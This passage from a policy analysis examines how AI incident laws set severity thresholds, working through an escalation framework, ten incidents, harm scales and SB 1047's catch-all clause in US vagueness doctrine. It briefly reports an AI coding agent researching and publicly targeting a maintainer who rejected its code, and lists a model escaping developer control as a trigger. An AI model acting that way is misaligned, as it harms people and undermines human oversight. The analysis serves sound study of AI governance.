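3. Immediate triggers: whether a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaped its developer's control, or someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model. Any of these is enough, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
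4. Pattern: whether the incident belongs with others that share a cause.
5. Severity: how bad the harm is on a five-level scale, on which level 4, "severe", is enough to escalate.
6. Spread: whether containing the incident takes more than one country.
7. Irreversibility: whether harm that nobody can undo has effects in other countries.
8. Near misses: whether the event exposed a weakness that other developers or countries may share.

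The result is an escalation, which mobilizes an international response, an alert, which shares information or offers help, or no action.

Under the rules of Gomez and colleagues, assessors consider irreversibility only if the harm is not severe enough by itself to escalate. A five-day hospital outage could therefore escalate on severity alone, even if the hospital recovered fully on the sixth day. The EU's infrastructure clause, by contrast, requires irreversibility as well as severity.

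### Ten incidents

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without consent, including images of minors | Escalate |
| Security researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
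| Users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospital stays and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody confirmed a role for AI | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
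| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user's violent conversations, and the user later carried out a school shooting | No action |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign that mass-produced fake news with AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |

Severity did not determine the outcome in the three cases that ended in no action. In the school shooting, AI might have helped the company detect the danger, but it did not cause the deaths. The targeting case fell outside the law's scope, although the researchers leave governments to decide whether to exclude military uses. A law can therefore measure harm well and still fail to cover mass deaths because of its rules on causation or scope.

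The researchers also varied the facts, such as how many countries an incident affected or whether the developer's data was available, to find the point at which the outcome changed. They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. They recommend having several organizations work through the same cases. The test also has no known correct answers to compare its results with, since nobody knows whether the Moltbook exposure *should* have led to an alert. It can therefore reveal rules that are hard to apply or give odd results, but not how often the rules are right.

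### Four layers of repair

Assessors judge irreversibility in four layers: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical state and restoring the social state. The Grok case shows why they need to judge each layer separately. The developer can switch off the image tool (containment), decide again who may use it and for what (control), and bring it back with working filters (technical state). These steps don't remove the copies on other people's phones or restore a teenager's standing at school (social state).

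The layers specify what somebody has to be able to restore, which "irreversible" alone leaves open. They also suggest a way to write a deadline. Engineers can often say within a day or two whether they have contained a fault, regained control and recovered the data, so a reporting duty could depend on those facts. Social repair takes months to judge, so a law could make it a factor in later decisions on penalties. In the welfare case, the agency would pass the technical test on the day it corrected the rule, and the lost tenancies would count when penalties were decided.

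The researchers rejected the number of people affected as a separate criterion and made it an input to severity, because it is relevant to how bad a harm is. They treated economic loss similarly, because a separate financial threshold would leave out non-financial harms. Treating the number of people as part of severity keeps two million misspelled names from counting as a serious harm. But when a moderate harm affects an enormous number of people, the outcome depends on how the severity scale combines the two.

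### When no single category is severe

Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any one category of harm, partly because existing scales were not built for them. Gomez and Machado write in their summary of the project, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. The scales also don't adjust for who the victims are, although the law treats a sexual image of a child very differently from one of an adult. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but severity ratings don't take these findings into account.

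Both cases were nevertheless escalated at the severity step, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a severe rating. The most likely explanation is that assessors rate the combined harm once they have grouped related incidents. That may well be the right result, but it requires them to add an injury to dignity to an injury to mental health, and two careful assessors could easily disagree about the total. An official who rated each category separately would not have escalated either case.

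Incidents can be grouped if they occur within a set period and share one of three types of root cause. A technical cause is a shared model, dataset or piece of infrastructure. A capability cause is similar behavior in different models, such as a tendency to make things up. A contextual cause is a shared pattern of use or the same adversary. The Grok images share a technical cause, so even the narrower EU rule for banks, which requires the same apparent root cause, would probably allow them to be counted together. Grouping psychological harm across several companies' chatbots requires the broader capability category. But a capability cause as broad as "models make things up" could connect thousands of unrelated mistakes, and any total would then look severe.

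Grouping across companies also requires data that no single company has. Gomez and Machado call for shared definitions, compatible records and agreements to exchange data. Even these measures would not have revealed the Russian campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them.

When thieves steal a model's weights, the developer knows about the theft but not how they use the model, and the people harmed don't know about the theft. A rule that applies only once harm is confirmed, as California's does for stolen weights, therefore depends on someone linking the harm to the theft. Gomez and colleagues' main argument for compulsory reporting is that developers have the most information at the early stage but the least incentive to report it.

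### Harms without a starting date

The psychological-harm case is an ongoing condition, with no event to report. According to OpenAI, about 500,000 ChatGPT users show mental-health risk factors each week. A fixed threshold below that number would require the same report every week, while a threshold of one million would not alert the regulator to a rise from 500,000 to 900,000.

In a workshop paper, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring for abnormal change instead. They borrow the idea from British financial regulation, which requires banks to set the maximum disruption they could tolerate in each important service. For AI, regulators and developers would agree on categories of harm, measure each one continuously, and then set tolerances. A reportable event would be a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a particular harm crossing its limit. OpenAI's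 figure is a single research snapshot, so it can't yet serve as a baseline.

Suppose a developer using such a system checks a random sample of one million users each week, and 0.07 percent of them normally show the risk factors. The developer would expect 700 cases. Chance alone will usually move the count by about 26 in either direction (the square root of 700). A week with 780 cases is about three times that far from the expected count, so it probably reflects a real change. A company with only 100,000 users would expect 70 cases, give or take about eight, and would need to see 95, a rise of more than a third, to be equally confident of a real change. This is one reason the researchers expect baselines to need data from several developers.

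The choice of baseline matters as much here as in the Senate bill's erosion clause. If a company recalculates its baseline every month and tolerates a 10 percent rise, the rate can grow by 5 percent a month without triggering a report, and after a year it will be 80 percent higher. Keeping the baseline fixed would prevent this. Like a percentage threshold, a rate also doesn't show growth in the number of users, so a regulator would want both the rate and the number.

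Setting a tolerance also means accepting the starting level, or at least deciding that it isn't worth a report. For psychosis this is partly reasonable, because many people would have the illness whether or not they used a chatbot, and a comparison with the general population could help separate those cases from ones linked to chatbot use. For sexual images of children, no regulator could defend a tolerance above zero. Monitoring could still reveal a sudden rise, but each image would have to remain an offense regardless of the trend. Gomez and colleagues warn that if nobody sets the baselines publicly, each developer will in effect set its own.

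### Deaths, privacy and democracy on one scale

A single five-level scale for every kind of harm requires someone to decide what loss of privacy is as bad as a given number of deaths. Gomez and colleagues concede that such a scale treats different kinds of harm as comparable and works best for harms that are easy to count.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) needed a common scale to compare 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk they knew about, looking five years ahead.

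Without new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With "pragmatic" measures, five remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None fell below 5 percent. On average, the experts rated false information almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks (3.44 against 3.49 out of 5) but gave it a lower chance of catastrophe (12.8 against 21 percent). They considered users and the public most vulnerable and assigned most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and governments and other rule-makers.

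How to interpret these results depends on the examples that defined each level. The study used ten types of harm, of which five matter most here.

| Type of harm | Level 3, substantial | Level 4, severe | Level 5, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 to 99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
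| Human and civil rights | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression | Breakdown of institutions and an authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |
| Privacy | Breach of up to 1 million people's identifiable data | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

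On this scale, a leak of 1.1 million people's data and a disaster that kills 500,000 people are both "severe". Each level covers a very wide range, so two harms at the same level aren't necessarily equal. But even the mildest harms at level 4 are poorly matched. They are roughly 100 deaths, a $100 million loss and a breach affecting just over a million people. Treating these as equal would make one death equivalent to a loss of $1 million or a leak of 10,000 people's data, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million.

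Saeri and colleagues don't defend any such exchange rate. They warn that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The mismatch also affects their main result. At $13 million per death, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, 130 times the $100 billion that also counts as catastrophic. An expert who expected AI-enabled fraud to cost $100 billion would have rated it catastrophic without expecting anyone to die, so the 18 risks above 10 percent can't all be read as forecasts of a million deaths. The panel may also have been more worried than most, because it consisted of AI risk specialists. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

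Whether a large data breach can share a severity level with mass deaths depends on what the level triggers. If "severe" means that one government calls another, both events probably deserve a call, even if one is worse. If the level sets the size of a fine, or decides which of two emergencies gets the only available team, treating them alike would be indefensible.

An alternative is to state openly the exchange rate between deaths and other losses. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. They set the boundaries between six levels by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the previous two. This gives 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on.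 They rounded the results and converted deaths into other losses.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Unemployed for a year or more, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant as $400 billion) | 12 million |
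| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 (probably meant as about 1 billion) |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living |

One death counts the same as $10 million in damage or about 300 people out of work for a year. The two doubtful figures look like misprints because they don't fit this rate, and Wisakanto and colleagues elsewhere give $500 billion in losses as an example of level 4. The top dollar figure doesn't fit either, perhaps because the rate would make it $5 quadrillion, which is more than the world's total wealth.

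If each of the two million households in the welfare case lost $400, the total of $800 million would equal 80 deaths on this scale and count as "tragic", while the Delphi scale would rate it "severe". The first scale states its conversion rates, so a critic who thinks 300 lost jobs are less serious than a death can argue for a different number. But it has no column for privacy, civil rights or democracy, so those harms affect the level only if somebody converts them into money or compares them with examples such as riots.

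Statutes that set thresholds in deaths and dollars also contain exchange rates between harms. California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion equates one person killed or seriously injured with $20 million of property damage. The ARCH Act's thresholds equate one death with $10 million and with five serious injuries. Like the Delphi study, these laws put unlike harms on the same level, but they cover only harms that courts and insurers are used to pricing.

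### The Grok images under four tests

At the peak, around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to Gomez and colleagues. A commentary in Just Security called this an easy case because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression, but argued that the global response still failed. California's attorney general invoked state law. The table applies four severity criteria to the episode, assuming that each law covers xAI and its model.

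| Test | Does the episode meet it? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No. Users made the images through thousands of separate requests, and the harm isn't on the list of conduct | No report of a catastrophic risk |
| S. 2938 (Senate bill) | Probably, if the model broke its operator's rules. Doubtful under the erosion clause | Testing for similar incidents, but no report or fine for the harm |
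| EU serious-incident test | Probably, as a large-scale breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | A report within 15 days under the code for general-purpose models |
| DORA-style count | No, if only clients count. Perhaps, if the people in the images count | A first report within a day, if the incident also meets another threshold |

SB 53 would exclude the episode even if a court accepted that more than 50 victims had suffered serious psychological injury. Users directed the model, so it didn't commit a listed crime without human oversight, and making a sexual image doesn't count as helping with a weapon.

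Under S. 2938, a single image could qualify if xAI's rules forbade it, so the bill would cover the episode regardless of its size. The erosion clause does require a significant harm, but it may not cover a fake image that one private person makes of another.

The EU test comes closest to describing what went wrong. Photographs of identifiable people are personal data, which the EU's Charter protects, and there were a great many images. An image generator isn't usually a high-risk system, so the report would have to come under the separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models. That duty's 15-day deadline is poorly suited to this kind of harm, because users would have made 2.4 million images before the report was due if the peak rate had continued.

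A DORA-style count of clients would leave out the people in the images. If a drafter counted them instead, the total would depend on how many images showed each person, which xAI could not easily tell. At the peak rate, users made 100,000 images in about 15 hours. That would be enough to reach DORA's fixed threshold if every image showed a different person, but with ten images per person it would take more than six days. The rest of DORA's test would be easier to apply. Media coverage and an impact in two EU countries are together enough to make an incident major, so a chatbot law that copied the whole test could have required a report without a count of the victims.

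The number of images is more useful than the number of victims for a fast report, because the developer can measure it every hour. A law could require notice within a day when the number of sexualized images of real people reaches, say, five times the previous month's average, and immediate notice of any sexualized image of a child. But the developer would need software that recognizes such images, and if that software worked reliably, the developer could have used it to block them. A count from a filter that failed to block the images would probably be too low, so the regulator would also need to examine its own random sample of the images.

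## What open-ended severity terms cost in court

A count of images, accounts or deaths works for harms that a drafter anticipated. To cover the rest, a drafter can add an open-ended clause, as California's legislature did in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year before he signed SB 53. Such a clause is easy to write but hard to apply, because when a state sues under it, a judge has to decide what it covers and whether the company could have known.

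### The catch-all in SB 1047

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in computing costs to train. Its severity criterion was "critical harm". In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both chambers passed, any of four harms counted if a model caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, resulting in mass casualties;
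- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to the first three.

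Even the first three were less exact than they looked, because the bill never defined "mass casualties". SB 53 later replaced the phrase with a number.

Nearly every duty in SB 1047 depended on this definition. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk. The attorney general could seek an injunction, or a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

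The penalty applied only if a violation caused injury, harm to property, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The resulting harm didn't have to be critical. A developer could therefore have owed $20 million over a single injury if a court found that its model had posed an unreasonable risk of some grave harm that the bill didn't name.

Few people argued about the catch-all itself. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to remove "a vague catch-all critical harm provision". The same item requested an exemption for military and intelligence operations, and Anthropic's only stated reason concerned authorized government use of force. The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's other proposals but kept the clause. A month later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and did not mention the clause. The California Chamber of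 Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) criticized the whole definition as too broad because it included automated phishing campaigns, though a phishing campaign would have qualified only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparable.

The bill's defenders mostly described it without mentioning the catch-all clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the clause in its summary, but defended the ban on release as limited to extreme cases, with unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage. At the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described the harm as weapons or losses above $500 million. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a forum post, went through Anthropic's proposals one by one, but its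 author admitted not knowing which clause Anthropic meant in the item on the catch-all.

Two commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* disagreed about how broadly courts would read the bill's phrase "other grave harms". One imagined a governor who sees a fake image online, calls it a threat to democracy and tells the attorney general to shut down Grok. This commenter thought a court could easily read the phrase to cover that case. The other was confident that judges would hold the state to the text, and offered to bet on it.

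Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. There is no sign that the catch-all clause influenced him. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so a court can't add to its list of conduct, which ends with a model escaping control.

### How courts decide that a law is too vague

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and the state had sued a developer under the catch-all clause, the developer would probably have argued that the clause was unconstitutionally vague. The US Constitution forbids governments from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have long held that punishing someone under an extremely unclear law violates this rule.

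A law with open-ended terms can fail in court for either of two reasons. It may not give fair notice, meaning that an ordinary person, or in this case an ordinary AI developer, could not tell what it requires. Or it may allow arbitrary enforcement, because it gives officials so little guidance that they can pick their targets as they like.

The court then has to decide how much vagueness to tolerate. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule and explained why courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. Companies can be expected to read the law before they act, and they can often ask the regulator what it means. Misreading a civil rule also leads to a financial penalty rather than a possible prison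 sentence. A vague law is easier to defend if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and harder if it may restrict speech.

Most of these factors would have favored California. The developers had lawyers, the penalties were civil, and the core duty was to take reasonable care, a standard that courts apply every day. But the bill did not require the state to prove that a developer knew its model was dangerous, and that omission would have counted against California. The speech factor would have depended on the case. If the attorney general had used the clause against fake images or political falsehoods, the developer could have argued that the model's output was protected speech, and a court that agreed would have applied a much stricter test.

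The looser standard still has limits, as *FCC v. Fox* (2012) shows. The Federal Communications Commission had found that two television networks broke its indecency rules with swearing at award shows and a few seconds of nudity in a drama. The Commission's published position was more lenient towards such brief moments when the programs aired, but it later tightened that position and applied it to the old broadcasts. The Supreme Court set the findings aside for lack of fair notice, without deciding whether the indecency policy itself was too vague. If a state announced in 2027 that a certain kind of harm was "comparable" and then penalized a developer for a model released in 2026, it would risk the same result.

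### The clause that failed

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the best guide to when a severity phrase fails altogether. A federal law raised the prison sentence for illegally possessing a gun from at most ten years to at least 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. It defined these to include burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, as well as any other crime involving conduct that presents a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Six justices held that this last clause was unconstitutionally vague.

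The justices objected to two uncertainties in combination. Judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, ignoring what the defendant had done. They then had to decide how much risk was enough, and the four named crimes were little help because they differ so much from one another. The Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases, and lower courts still disagreed about it. But the justices said they did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

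That distinction matters for SB 1047's catch-all, which would have applied both after a disaster and before a release. After a disaster, a judge would have compared an actual harm with the three listed ones, a kind of judgment that the Court did not call into question in *Johnson*. Before a release, the developer would have had to imagine a harm, estimate its likelihood, and decide whether it would be as severe as the listed ones. This is closer to what the Court rejected, though the developer would have been testing a real model.

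The clause would probably have survived a challenge to the whole law, but courts might have rejected some uses of it. The civil label alone would not have protected it. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar phrase in a deportation law because the consequences were so severe, even though deportation is a civil proceeding. "Significant erosion" in S. 2938 is even looser than SB 1047's wording but carries little such risk, since no fine depends on it. The ARCH Act is at greater risk because it combines "significant disruption" with an unlimited penalty.

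### Reading a catch-all by its neighbors

Courts usually try to narrow an unclear phrase before they strike it down. When a general phrase follows a list of specific items, they presume that it covers only things of the same kind. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from inspectors. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". Five justices concluded that the law didn't cover fish, even though a fish is a tangible object. Four of them reasoned that "tangible object", next to "record" and "document", meant an object that stores information.

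A judge would have read SB 1047's fourth item in the same way. Its wording would have helped somewhat, because it required the harm to be to "public safety and security" and to be similar in severity to the harms in the other items.

The fake image that angered the governor would almost certainly have fallen outside it, since nothing in the first three items resembles offense or embarrassment. The two million wrongful refusals in the welfare case probably would have too. A lawyer might argue that losing an income is a harm to "security", but the same bill uses the phrase "economic security" when it defines critical infrastructure, which suggests that the drafters would have written "economic security" here if they had meant it.

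The case of the sixty patients who die because a model gives a hospital wrong doses is harder. Sixty deaths are presumably mass casualties, so the severity is comparable. The state would argue that the fourth item, the catch-all, is meant for a listed amount of harm that happens in an unlisted way. The developer would answer that the legislature limited the third item to conduct that would be a serious crime, and that a court shouldn't use the fourth to remove that limit. Both readings are reasonable, and only a lawsuit would have settled the question.

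Reading a catch-all narrowly, in line with the examples listed beside it, protects developers from the most extreme interpretations, but the catch-all then covers little beyond those examples. If it covers only deaths and physical damage, it reaches almost no harm to civil liberties or public administration, or other harm without casualties. Narrow reading also doesn't always produce a stable meaning. In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court used the neighboring crimes to narrow a catch-all clause, and held that drunk driving wasn't similar enough to burglary or arson to fall under it. Seven years later, in *Johnson*, the Court struck the clause down.

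### Proving that one model did it

Even if a court accepts a state's reading of a severity term, the state must still prove causation, which is hardest for the harms that thresholds based on casualties or dollar losses miss. Suppose that each year 14 in every 10,000 adults who use a certain chatbot have a first episode of psychosis, compared with 10 in every 10,000 who don't use it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the chatbot accounts for 4 of every 14 cases among its users, or 29 percent. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. No single user could show that on these figures alone, because the rate among users would have to exceed 20 in 10,000. Yet if the chatbot had 50 million users, there would be 20,000 additional cases a year.

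An attorney general who sues over the total harm has an easier task than a single patient, but must still show which company's model was responsible, even when many people use several models. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share, which was fair because every manufacturer sold the same drug. AI models behave differently from one another, so a developer's share of users is a poor measure of its share of the harm.

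SB 1047 would have helped somewhat with proving causation, by requiring developers to take reasonable care that their models' actions, and any critical harm that followed, could be reliably attributed to those models. Investigators can use logs and identifiers to trace a cyberattack to an AI agent, but not to determine what made a user ill.

### Too many reports, or none

A company also has to apply an open-ended term to its own incidents, usually within days. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how some companies respond to an uncertain rule by doing more than it requires, out of caution, while others unintentionally do less and are punished. The paper is about uncertainty over which models a law covers, but uncertainty over which harms it covers has the same effects.

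Whether a company reports an event depends on how the cost of an unnecessary report compares with the cost of missing a required one. If a report costs $20,000 in staff and legal time, and failing to file a required one costs $1 million, it makes sense to report any event with more than a 2 percent chance of qualifying. The regulator then receives dozens of irrelevant reports for each useful one. But if each report also brings $2 million in lawsuits and lost sales, staying silent is cheaper even when the company is certain that the event qualifies, and it can use a vague definition to justify not reporting.

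Short deadlines make this worse. Anthropic argued that a 72-hour limit would distract the people dealing with an incident and asked for 15 days, which SB 53 later adopted for most reports.

Vague severity terms do help one group inside the company, employees who report risks. SB 1047 protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a broader reading of "critical harm" made it safer for them to speak. Anthropic considered the protection too broad and feared it would lead to leaks about matters that had little to do with catastrophe.

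### Who gets to stretch the words

SB 1047 would have allowed California's attorney general, an elected politician, to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. Anthropic called this "a vector for overreach" and urged the state not to use the law for unrelated goals. A judge would still have had to grant the injunction, but a lawsuit can be expensive enough that a developer removes a lawful feature to avoid one, and then no judge rules on what the clause means.

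An earlier version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. In its first letter, Anthropic warned that the division's "opinions or political agenda" could harm the industry, and the legislature removed it. Fewer officials could then have interpreted "critical harm" too broadly, but nobody would have had clear authority to define the term in a binding rule. A developer unsure what the catch-all covered would have had only non-binding guidance until a court ruled on it.

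### Judges already decide what is irreparable

Supporters of open-ended terms can reply that judges often rate harm without numbers. Before granting a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting while a lawsuit continues, a federal court must decide whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer "irreparable harm". The leading case is *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the lawsuit, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. The Court rejected the lower courts' view that a possibility of irreparable harm was enough. The Navy won because the Court gave more weight to its training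 than to any harm to the whales.

Over many cases, judges have given "irreparable" a workable meaning, which in this setting is roughly harm that a later payment could not put right. Lost wages usually don't qualify, because a court can award them afterwards. Lost welfare benefits often do, partly because poor families can't wait and partly because federal courts can't order a state to pay overdue benefits out of its treasury. The US Supreme Court established that rule in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a case about late welfare payments in Illinois. Two million refused claimants could therefore tell a federal judge on the second day that their loss was irreparable, even though the agency might choose to pay them back.

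Judges decide whether harm is "irreparable" quickly and with incomplete evidence, which critics of open-ended AI rules consider impossible. But an injunction mostly governs the future. The defendant hears the argument, receives an order that must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and is not penalized for having misjudged the word "irreparable" beforehand. The comparison therefore supports letting a judge stop a dangerous deployment under an open-ended standard much more than it supports fining a developer for not having known that the standard applied.

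Vague terms make companies pay for lawyers and unnecessary reports, but precise thresholds also have drawbacks. If a threshold excludes a harm, the victims bear the loss and nobody has to record it. For example, SB 53 does not cover an incident with exactly 50 casualties and little property damage, however clearly the developer foresaw it.

Numerical thresholds are also less exact than they seem when the duty applies before any harm. In its first letter, Anthropic proposed avoiding this difficulty by letting developers write their own safety plans and holding them liable if a catastrophe followed. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* objected that this works only for damage the company can pay for. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, but not for $400 billion, so the threat of liability is too weak for the worst cases. If that is right, some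 duties have to apply in advance, however the law words its threshold.

### What each drafting remedy gives up

Legislatures have several ways to make an open-ended term easier to live with. The table applies them to SB 1047's catch-all.

| Remedy | How the clause might work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical proxy | 100,000 people lose power, money or medical care for more than a day | Harms that nobody thought to count |
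| Listed examples | The law names events that count and events that don't | Certainty about anything unlike the examples |
| Agency rule | An agency defines "comparable severity" | Speed, and some democratic control |
| Advance ruling | A developer asks whether a forecast harm would count | Usefulness in an emergency |
| Open term for reports only | The clause requires a report but carries no fine for the harm | Deterrence of harms outside the precise list |

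Numerical proxies lose accuracy over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how US export controls in the 1990s defined supercomputers by their theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers kept passing the limit, the government kept raising it, and eventually the measure became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. Severity thresholds go out of date more slowly. A death count keeps its meaning, but inflation of 3 percent a year would cut the real value of a fixed $1 billion threshold by about a quarter in ten years. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation annually. A drafter can also keep the open-ended term and add a number as an alternative condition, as the White House did for breaches that expose 100,000 people's data.

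Examples are useful only if they show where the threshold is. The crimes listed in the *Johnson* statute didn't show this because they had no common level of risk. Most drafters list only obvious disasters, which nobody would dispute. A drafter could instead describe pairs of similar events, such as a two-hour failure of a city's emergency phone line that doesn't count and a two-day failure that does.

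Agency rules can be far more detailed than a statute, but they are slow to make. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, a process that can last from several months to several years. Agency rules are also easier to challenge in court since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

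The paper illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". The Energy Department had included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected to including any of 1 horsepower or more. In 2011 a court upheld the department's reading because the law was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Today a judge would more likely choose whichever reading seemed better. If the disputed word were "significant" or "grave", the judge's own sense of severity would replace the agency's.

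Congress can avoid most of this problem by expressly authorizing an agency to define the term. It must still give the agency some guiding principle, but courts have accepted very general ones, and requiring harm comparable in severity to a list of disasters would probably be enough. *Loper Bright* binds only federal courts reviewing federal agencies. California's courts follow their own approach, giving an agency's interpretation more or less weight depending on the circumstances.

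Advance rulings exist in several fields. Under the federal law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department and ask whether it would break the law. The department has 30 days to answer once it has all the facts. An AI developer could similarly ask whether a harm it had forecast would count as critical. The procedure would be useless during an incident, especially under a deadline like the EU's two days. Companies might also avoid it because asking would reveal to the regulator that they think their models could do something terrible.

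The last remedy, keeping the open term for reports and the precise ones for penalties, seems the most promising for harms that nobody yet knows how to measure. But a duty to report needs some penalty behind it, and a fine for failing to report a "grave" harm would make the penalty depend on the vague word again. A legislature could fine only a company that knowingly concealed a harm it had itself rated as grave, or that refused to report after the regulator had told it in writing that the event counted as grave. Both versions would punish only companies that acted knowingly, a limit that helped make the law in *Hoffman Estates* easier to defend. The first would also need protection for employees, since a company could otherwise avoid the fine by never writing a rating down.

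A revised SB 1047 could have applied the catch-all to incident reports and safety plans, but not to the ban on release or the ban's penalties. The state would then have had no penalty for the first grave harm missing from its list, but it would have had a report of that harm when deciding whether to add it.
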